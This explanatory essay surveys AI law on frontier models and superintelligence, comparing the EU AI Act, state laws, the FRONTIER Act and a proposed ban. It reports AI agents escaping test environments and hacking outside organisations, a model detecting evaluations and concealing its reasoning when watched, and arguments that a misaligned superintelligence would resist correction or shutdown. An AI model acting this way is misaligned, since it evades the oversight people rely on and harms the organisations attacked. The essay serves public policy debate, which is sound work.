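# Whether AI law could be too weak to stop the dangers of superintelligence

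## What AI law does now and what superintelligence would ask of it

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including mathematics, persuasion and planning. Several companies are trying to build it. The European Union and three American states have passed laws on frontier models, which are today's most capable general-purpose AI models, and on frontier developers, the companies that train them. Most of these laws require developers to assess the dangers of their models and report what they find. People disagree about whether such laws could prevent a disaster with a far more capable system.

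The word "superintelligence" has no settled legal meaning. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban it. Their summary, quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". That wording would include a system that only equalled people, which is a lower bar than the usual sense of the term. The summary also covers any system capable enough to dominate humans, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

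People might want such a ban because they worry about loss of control and recursive self-improvement. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside its developer's or user's control. This can range from a program that gets out of its test environment to one that nobody can switch off. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems build more capable successors, with less and less human involvement.

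The argument that superintelligence threatens everyone alive starts from the claim that developers cannot yet reliably give a model the aims they intend, or check which aims it has acquired. While people remain more capable than the model, they can usually catch the error and retrain it. A superintelligence with the wrong aims would have a reason to resist correction, since it could not achieve those aims if people shut it down, and it might be able to resist successfully. Recursive self-improvement could turn a model that a company can correct into one it cannot before anyone outside the company notices. A sceptic can deny that such systems would pursue aims of their own at all, that skill at cognitive work would give them power over the physical world, or that the transition would be quick.

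Some leaders of the AI industry share this fear. A researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that AI could "kill us all in a decade". On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging slower development, and WLRN reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. Two days later President Donald Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". The executives giving the warning know the technology in detail and have a great deal of money at stake in it, though their agreement does not establish that the danger is real.

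### Four tasks for a safety law

A law against this kind of catastrophe has to cover the right systems, including models that developers use internally before or without releasing them to the public. Officials then have to learn what those systems can do, through tests, documents or people who work on them. Somebody needs the power to order a repair, halt a training run or take a model out of service, and has to use it in time. Regulators of cars or medicines can recall a product after the first injuries and still prevent most of the harm. If a superintelligence escaped control, a recall might no longer be possible, so the order would have to come before then, while the evidence was still incomplete.

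A law can fail at these tasks because it is too weak or because it is aimed at the wrong thing. Suppose a country requires developers to test every new model for the ability to copy itself onto outside computers, and fines a company $1 million for skipping the test. A developer that expects to earn $2 billion from an early release skips the test and pays the fine. This law addresses a real danger but is too weak, and a heavier penalty or a power to block the release would fix it.

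A hypothetical neighbouring country could let its regulator ban any model and imprison executives who disobey, but only once a company has offered the model to the public. If a developer kept its best model in-house, used it to design a successor, and lost control of the successor in its own data centre, it would have broken no rule. Longer prison terms would therefore not help, and legislators would have to change the law's scope to cover unreleased models.

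Both faults can arise from honest error or from regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public.

### The European Union's AI Act

Legislators need to identify dangerous models before anyone knows exactly what the models can do. They usually do this with a compute threshold, a number of arithmetic operations used in training above which legal duties apply. Computation is only a rough proxy for ability, but a developer can estimate how much training will use before it begins.

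The EU's AI Act uses such a threshold to identify "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act defines systemic risk as risk that comes from a model's high-impact capabilities and can spread widely, with serious effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, as it stood on 27 July 2026, a model falls into this class if technical evaluation finds that it has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). The Commission, the EU's executive, can also place a model in the class by its own decision, even if it is below the threshold. The Commission must amend the threshold when progress in algorithms or hardware makes it obsolete, and can do so without a new statute.

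Providers of these models have had legal duties since 2 August 2025. They must notify the Commission, as the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* explains. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* gives the rest:

- Providers must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, which include adversarial testing, the deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave.
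- They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including risks that stem from the model's development.
- They must document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay".
- They must protect the model, and the physical infrastructure it runs on, against cyberattack.

The wording is broad, and much of the detail comes from a voluntary code of practice. Companies can demonstrate compliance by following the code, but those that don't follow it must satisfy the Commission another way. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

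For the first year, the Commission could discuss these duties with providers but could not enforce them. Its AI Office began enforcement on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026) describes an escalating set of powers. The office can demand documents. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model, with independent experts and access to the source code. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the provider to reduce the risk, restrict its model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts the ceiling for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion.

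On paper, the EU can act against a model on its market. Its power to act before release is less certain, because the definition of a general-purpose model in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

Recent incidents have already raised questions about how far that exclusion extends. In July 2026 an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks without constant human supervision) running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations after reaching the internet during testing. On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January. Its unnamed sources thought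 the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment despite the research exemption. Officially, the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies.

### California, New York and Illinois

The American laws come from the states. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the country's first frontier safety law and notes that Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would revise it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) observes that the version she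 signed on 27 March 2026 closely resembles California's law. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act.

Only California's law is in effect in December 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California* (2026). Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that most of the Illinois act takes effect the same day, but that its central duties do not apply until 2028.

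The three share their main definitions almost word for word. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure, and the count includes later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million together with their affiliates. What the laws target is catastrophic risk. In the text of SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, this means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

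- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The law therefore covers loss of control, but it measures the harm by a number of deaths or a dollar amount of damage that a superintelligence could exceed many times over. It does not count lawful federal government activity as a catastrophic risk.

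California's law relies mainly on a "frontier AI framework" that every large frontier developer must write and publish. The framework must describe how the developer decides which capabilities are dangerous, what precautions it then takes, how it uses outside assessors, how it guards unreleased models against theft, and how it manages risks from internal use. The statute prescribes these topics but lets the developer set the standards. The developer must follow its published framework, but it may later loosen the framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

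A large developer must also publish, with each new frontier model, a summary of its risk assessments and of any role outsiders played in them. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it specifies. The state's public records law does not give the public access to the summaries sent to that office. Employees who work on safety risks may take serious concerns to the state attorney general or a federal authority, and the company may not retaliate.

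All three states also require developers to report any "critical safety incident". The term covers theft of a model that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and loss of control that causes death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. Such deception is the only incident on the list that developers must report before anyone has been harmed.

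The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds a supervisor, an office within the Department of Financial Services that administers the law and whose costs large developers pay. These developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statute lists the statement's contents as names, addresses, owners and contacts, and they do not include a finding that the model is safe.

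*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out Illinois's yearly independent audit as a significant step beyond the other two states. In the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed, auditors must have experience with specialists in frontier-model safety and no financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not tie their pay to the result. Auditors may see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish their report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. They assess whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, so a company could pass by faithfully following an undemanding framework.

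The reporting deadlines and penalties differ more than the definitions do.

| Law | Training computation | Incident report due | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 operations, or Commission decision | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation |
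| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 operations | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 operations | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The state laws mainly serve the second of the four tasks, finding out what the systems can do. None of them gives an official the power to halt a training run or recall a model because it is dangerous, and their drafters did not promise such a power. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that they intended "to create more transparency", and that safety would depend in part on developers taking due care.

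### Washington and the three positions

The United States has no federal statute on frontier models, so federal policy rests on executive orders and voluntary pledges by companies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes the executive order of 11 December 2025, which directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order adds no safety duties for developers. It binds federal agencies but not the states, so state laws stand unless a court strikes them down or federal law preempts (overrides) them.

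The major developers had voluntarily adopted safety frameworks before any state required them. California's legislators acknowledged this but found that not all developers were reporting consistently or in enough detail. A company can also abandon a voluntary promise without legal penalty. SB 53 partly addresses this, since a large developer that breaks its published framework now risks a fine.

In the autumn of 2026, Congress was considering several bills, including the FRONTIER Act, which would license private bodies to assess developers and let the commerce secretary restrict a company's work in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk". There are three main positions on what Congress should do and whether any such law could be enough. Advocates of a ban, including Sanders and Casar, argue that audits and fines cannot make superintelligence safe to build and that the law should forbid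 building it. Supporters of gradual regulation would start with disclosure and outside assessment, then add stronger powers as models become more capable and officials learn how to judge them. The third camp expects hasty or heavy rules to do more damage than the risks they are meant to prevent.

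## The case that only a ban would be enough

Advocates of a ban on superintelligence mostly welcome audits and incident reports. They object that such rules depend on evidence about systems that already exist, and that a superintelligence could fake the evidence or do its damage before anyone had gathered it. Their argument has five steps:

1. Nobody can yet show that a superintelligent system would be safe.
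2. A system capable of killing everyone might also be capable of recognising its developers' tests and passing them.
3. If such a system had the wrong aims and escaped control, people could not undo the harm.
4. Rules for testing, fining or recalling a finished system would therefore come too late.
5. The law should forbid anyone to build a superintelligence, at least until someone can show that it is safe.

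Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) brought this case to a wide audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), a paper they co-wrote, argues that AI progress will not stop at human ability, and that a superintelligence would very probably pursue goals of its own, and very probably the wrong ones. The paper predicts human extinction if researchers build a superintelligence with anything like present methods.

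In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a Statement on Superintelligence calling for a ban on its development, to be lifted only once there was broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely, and strong public support. Within days the statement had over 30,000 signatures, including those of the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), a hostile account. A person could sign without sharing MIRI's forecast, simply because the public has never agreed to building superintelligence.

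In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* (2026), Michael Dickens, who writes about extinction risk, also calls for a strong international agreement against building superintelligence until someone can prove it safe. The Sanders and Casar bill would impose a permanent ban.

The two legislators argue more from the events of 2026 than from theory. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all admitted that their systems escaped control and hacked other companies. All three had also promised in some form to pause if their technology got ahead of their safeguards, and the release accuses them of taking no meaningful steps to keep their word. That charge now needs qualifying, because OpenAI stopped its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that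 its Astra model was extremely good at hacking, and Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Both companies decided for themselves when to stop and for how long.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. It would be a world first if it passed. Breese (2026), in *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*, found that no country had a law specific to superintelligence, although Britain's AI minister said that copyright law and a shortage of data centres amounted to a ban there.

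Under the bill, a system is illegal if it either matches people's general ability or could disempower humanity. The official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* by Sanders and Casar, also covers systems that someone could easily modify to reach human-level performance. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* describes the version unveiled later as covering systems that exceed human performance across most tasks.

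Work on the most advanced systems would stop at once. It could resume only when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. Companies would then need a federal charter to build advanced AI, and would have to give regulators full access to their systems, staff and facilities. They would also have to submit plans before starting development and get approval before releasing a model to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would monitor frontier models throughout their lives, including the unreleased models that a law on commercial products can miss.

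Some of the bill's prohibitions would apply well before superintelligence. Casar said it would outlaw "AI building AI", his phrase for recursive self-improvement. It would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify their own functions. Such bans are hard to draft. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline would count as self-improvement.

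Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, a term the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could lose its charter and have to surrender its technology to the government for destruction. Both penalties are much harsher than the fines in the state laws. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements, since other countries could otherwise build the banned technology.

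A few people inside the industry support the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz, who was speaking personally, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the present course. The Alliance for Secure AI, which also wants Congress to confront superintelligence, praised the sponsors but declined to endorse the ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, told Roll Call that "a more measured approach" was necessary.

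In September the bill had little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won both houses in the November midterms and take control in January 2027. Bills from the old Congress lapse then, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. Some Democrats want to act sooner. In Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona argues that a pause and a ban cannot wait until 2027, and Hinton gives Congress "maybe a year" to act.

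A Democratic majority would not necessarily pass a ban, however. The bill's sponsors come from the party's progressive wing, and Congress has struggled to agree even on much milder rules. President Trump told the United Nations in September that he would not stifle the industry's growth. If he vetoed the bill, its supporters would need two-thirds of each house to override him.

### Why supporters think milder rules would fail

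Dickens supports milder laws, partly because they might lead to stronger ones, but expects them to reduce the risk of extinction only slightly. If companies had to announce large training runs in advance, officials would know a run was coming but could do nothing about it without a further law. Dickens considers the developers' existing safety frameworks woefully inadequate, and expects companies to drop them when they become inconvenient. A law requiring companies to publish and follow a framework might even encourage them to promise less.

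In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) raises a similar worry about risk reports. He observes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's law and keeps another as its own safety policy. He values the reports that companies publish in good faith but cannot see how to specify a report that would be hard for companies to game.

Dickens thinks incident reporting depends on luck, because the first serious incident might go unnoticed or might kill everyone. Events in the summer of 2026 gave him some support. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that AI agents began to break loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI did not disclose this until the end of July, and an outside investigation in August found that it was much worse than the company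 had first implied. But the agents did not cause a catastrophe, and the public learned of them while there was still time to respond. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, by the campaigner Andrea Miotti (2026), urges governments to use that time and act now, without waiting for another warning.

Dickens expects somewhat more from tests for dangerous capabilities, though he doubts that they would detect an extinction-level danger in time. The tests also give companies a target to train towards, and finding a fault in a model does not repair it. Some models can already tell when they are being tested. Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that Astra could do so about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not say whether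 the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed legislation that would go well beyond disclosure. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asks for five things:

- risk assessments whenever a company starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally;
- mandatory outside testing, with government power to block a model's training, internal use or release;
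- embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to an employee's;
- a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a much more capable model may help build its successors;
- safety thresholds that companies must meet before they advance their models further.

Casar replied that Congress must ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Common Dreams collected other criticisms. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI thought nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued that regulators cannot judge models case by case because no scientist knows how to reliably determine a model's future dangers. They feared companies would carry on as dangerously as before, "but now with a stamp of approval".

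Their colleague Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Progress would slow but not stop, because people and older models would continue the research during the wait. These are middle estimates from his group's own model, with wide uncertainty on either side, and they assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement in a model.

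Lifland supports the waiting period but wants a longer one, because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, negotiate an international slowdown, and resume cautiously only if the negotiations failed. His position is less absolute than the Sanders and Casar bill, since he accepts most of the argument for a ban but doesn't want a permanent one.

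### How much depends on the tests

Hardly anyone disputes that extinction would be irreversible, but that does not by itself justify a ban. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the UN Security Council in September that even a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe would be unacceptable, yet he asked for international standards and incident reporting, not a ban. The claim that nobody can yet show a superintelligence to be safe is not enough by itself either. A regulator could refuse to license any system until its developer had shown it to be safe, and if no developer could do so, nobody could lawfully build one. Strict licensing would fail where a ban might succeed only if a developer could present convincing but false evidence of safety. The case for a ban therefore depends most on the claim that a dangerous system could pass safety tests.

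Suppose a regulator tests new models, one in five of which has dangerous aims. Every safe model passes, and nine in ten dangerous models fail. A model that passes then has only about a 2.4 percent chance of being dangerous, down from 20 percent. But if dangerous models can recognise the test and behave well until it is over, they all pass, and the chance stays at 20 percent.

Astra falls between these cases. It recognised about half its tests, so the testers could still learn something from its behaviour in the rest. They also knew that their methods had weakened, and they told the company. Regulation short of a ban could have helped here, by requiring OpenAI to hold the model back until the testers could reach a judgement. But a more capable model might hide that it recognised the tests, and the testers would then have no reason to warn anyone.

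If tests work only up to some level of capability, the law could allow development below that level, relying on the tests, and forbid it above. The limit would have to be well below superintelligence. Officials would have to set it before the tests failed, without knowing exactly at what level that would happen, and make sure that no single training run went far past it.

Bensinger and colleagues cite the board game Go as a reason to expect such jumps. In about a year, Go programs went from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the best. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can practise against itself without limit, but it cannot practise running a company or a laboratory that way. Recursive self-improvement might still bring sudden gains in many fields at once, which is a reason to restrict it even if one rejects the rest of the case for a ban.

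The same doubt about tests is a problem for the Sanders and Casar bill. The new department would have to find out whether a system could deceive people or match human performance, and a model that can fool its developer might also hide an ability from an inspector. The temporary pause largely avoids this problem, because officials could enforce it by watching data centres for large training runs. Once the pause ended, the department would be approving advanced models on evidence that advocates of a ban don't trust. Their argument therefore supports the pause better than it supports the approvals that would follow.

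### Amodei's reply

Amodei wants to slow AI down but considers a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His first reason is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI before democracies do. Mowshowitz answers that this is an argument against a pause by one side, and asks whether Amodei would support a pause that bound every relevant party. Bengio told the Security Council that the AI race is "the product of choices", not a law of nature.

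Even people who want everyone to stop disagree about whether one company should go first. The blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause but opposes a campaign focused on getting companies to stop unilaterally. *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains his position, then argues the other side. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes a conditional pause, in which a company would halt its work on more capable models, move the staff to safety research and products, and resume training if the others did not follow. The company would lose only a limited part of its lead, so this is more feasible than an unconditional stop.

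Amodei's second reason is that a pause would delay AI's benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Casar replies that nobody would lose ChatGPT, and Rodriguez adds that today's models could already transform science and medicine. But if some cures need more capable models, people would die because a ban delayed those cures. Whether a ban would still be justified depends largely on the probability of extinction, which Hinton puts at 10 to 20 percent and others put far lower.

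Amodei believes that AI can be built safely, and promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He thinks the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something seems wrong. Looking inside could partly answer the worry about tests, because an examiner who can read a model's internal workings need not rely on its behavior in them. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei expects these methods to be good enough for superintelligence, or of how Anthropic would discover in time that they were not.

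## The case for regulation that tightens by steps

Many people who think AI could cause a catastrophe, including Amodei, still oppose a ban. They want legislators to tighten the law in stages, first requiring disclosure, then requiring independent checks, and then giving the government the power to stop a model. They expect officials to learn from each stage what they need to know for the next.

Supporters began with disclosure partly because they could not get stronger rules. In June 2026 Amodei recalled that it had been hard to interest most policymakers and companies in anything but laissez-faire. Safety advocates, including Anthropic, had therefore concentrated on measures such as transparency laws and chip export controls, which might make a faster response possible later. He added that these measures were not enough.

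### Radical optionality

A detailed defence of starting small comes from the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, advise governments to avoid overregulating AI in the short term while they build the capacity to regulate it competently later. The essay starts from four assumptions:

- AI could transform society within ten years, at least as much as the industrial revolution did.
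- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or what benefits and risks they will bring.
- A technology with such large military uses will need some government oversight.
- Competent institutions take years to build.

Governments could regulate AI too little or too much. Winter and Bullock think that overregulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because countries kept burning fuels that pollute the air. They also think governments are bad at predicting technology. In 1992 Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to regulate home taping, and the personal computer made most of the act obsolete almost at once. A detailed law on superintelligence might become outdated just as quickly, and such laws are hard to change once passed.

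But the essay also rejects leaving AI to the market. Hardly anyone would let private citizens buy unlimited nuclear weapons, and transformative AI might have comparable military importance. An unprepared government might panic when the danger became obvious and impose rules that hurt the industry without protecting the public. Institutions also tend to notice exponential growth late. For over a decade, the International Energy Agency kept predicting that the growth of solar power would level off or fall, while the industry grew by about 25 percent a year.

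This is why Winter and Bullock want governments to start building institutions now. A regulator has to recruit scarce experts, arrange secure ways to test models and share information, and obtain legal powers flexible enough for systems that nobody has seen yet. If it starts only once the risks are unmistakable, it will probably finish too late. The strategy is "radical" because Winter and Bullock would spend almost without limit, even on measures with a 95 percent chance of achieving nothing. A $1 billion programme with those odds is worth its cost if success would be worth more than $20 billion, and a disaster on the scale they have in mind would cost far more.

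The essay addresses its last argument to people who want stricter rules. When it was published in April 2026, California and New York had already passed transparency laws, but according to the essay, an international ban on frontier development had no realistic chance of becoming law soon. It suggests that supporters of a ban should back the smaller measures and keep campaigning for the ban.

Nuclear power is an imperfect comparison, because a country that regulated its reactors too heavily can relax the rules and build more, but nobody could correct a mistake that caused human extinction. Winter and Bullock answer that powerful AI "in the right hands" might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so delay could be disastrous too. That benefit depends on people keeping control of the AI, and advocates of a ban doubt that people could.

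Supporters of gradual regulation must also decide who should check the developers. Dean Ball, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, rejects an agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, which licenses medicines. Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, doubts that one body could understand the full range of AI's risks, and worries that the industry and AI's opponents could put political pressure on it. He wants the private sector to do much of the work of verifying safety claims.

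### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act combines private verification with federal power. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July 2026 as H.R. 9925. Like the Sanders and Casar bill, it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the detailed rules, receive developers' reports and license the organisations that check them. A company's duties would depend on its tier, which would be set by its revenue and its spending on AI development over the previous three years. Each tier would also carry the duties of the tiers below it.

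| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year; report on risks from internal use |
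| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Retain a licensed organisation to judge whether its precautions are adequate |

A company must meet both financial tests to enter a tier, so a laboratory that had spent $10 billion but had nothing to sell yet would stay in the lowest one. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds by regulation, which would narrow the law's coverage, but only Congress could lower them. This is awkward for a law meant to grow stricter over time.

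The frameworks cover much the same topics as California's. California lets each developer set its own standards, whereas the Under Secretary would have to issue minimum requirements within 180 days and review them every year. The auditor would then report each year whether the company had substantially complied with its framework, as in Illinois.

FRONTIER would require a report on a loss of control even if nobody was hurt, while state laws count a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The escapes of 2026 would probably have qualified, and OpenAI would then have had to tell the government within 72 hours of learning enough to believe that it had lost control of a model.

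The biggest addition is the independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to assess the very large developers. An applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry and explain how it will test a developer's precautions and keep its methods current. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if advances in technology make those methods obsolete, so the checks can become more demanding without a new statute.

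The developer must give its IVO unredacted records and access to its staff and systems, including what the IVO needs to assess internal use. At least every six months, the IVO reports to the developer and the government at the same time. The developer then has 14 days to describe how it will correct any faults, and the IVO has another seven days to judge whether that is enough. If new information invalidates an earlier favourable finding, the IVO must report this within a week. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary may then issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict the model.

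An IVO has much less leverage when a serious fault is not yet an emergency. The bill sets a penalty of up to $1 million a day for refusing access or misrepresenting the response to a report, but none for rejecting the IVO's advice. The Under Secretary's regulations might require some corrections. If they don't, the government could know that a company's precautions were inadequate and still be unable to restrict the model until catastrophe was imminent.

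### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

An auditor checks whether a developer has kept its promises, and an IVO would also check whether those promises were good enough. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office gives the benchmark as "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Under the bill, mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

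On the simplest reading, a model passes if B > p × L, where B is its expected benefit, p is the probability of a catastrophe and L is the loss a catastrophe would cause. Suppose a model's expected benefits are worth $300 billion and the IVO values each life at $10 million. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people then counts as an expected loss of $10 billion, so the model passes easily.

On the same scale, the death of all 8 billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. If the chance of that were 1 in 100,000, the expected loss would be $800 billion and the model would fail, but at 1 in a million it would be $80 billion and the model would pass. No test could distinguish those two probabilities for a kind of system that has never existed. The bill doesn't specify what value to place on a life, or whether to count the people who would never be born.

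Even with perfect estimates of risk and benefit, the standard would permit some risks that look unreasonable. It sets no upper limit on risk, so it could allow an enormous danger if the expected benefits were also enormous. It also compares only total benefit with total risk, so once a model's benefits outweighed its risk, the developer could refuse a cheap precaution that would halve the remaining risk. Congress could fix this second problem by also requiring every precaution that prevents more harm than it costs.

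The state laws contain no standard for how much danger is too much. FRONTIER would require someone outside the company to make that judgement and defend it in writing. The estimates might be reasonable for a danger such as cyberattacks, where past incidents give the IVO some evidence, but they would be weakest for superintelligence.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's five principles, published on 30 November 2026, go further than FRONTIER in several ways. The bill would have large developers summarise the risks of internal use about every three months, but Amodei wants an assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, compares the embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who work inside the banks they oversee.

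Amodei would also make the power to stop a model much broader. FRONTIER would let the commerce secretary intervene only if catastrophe is imminent, whereas Amodei would let the government, or testers it licenses, block a model's training as well as its release. He would also set capability thresholds that a company could not cross without matching gains in safety and security. He wants federal law to be a minimum that states may exceed, while FRONTIER would bar states from adding their own duties in the areas it covers.

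FRONTIER has nothing like Amodei's proposed limit on recursive self-improvement. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the passage in which Amodei describes self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter training data. At the other end, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, without humans intervening or understanding the process. Amodei thinks AI may soon be capable of this, and he thinks no company should allow it.

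He would draw the line with the waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. This would give people some time to study a model before it helped shape its successor. The agency would still have to decide what counts as help, the same difficulty Lorica saw in the Sanders and Casar bill.

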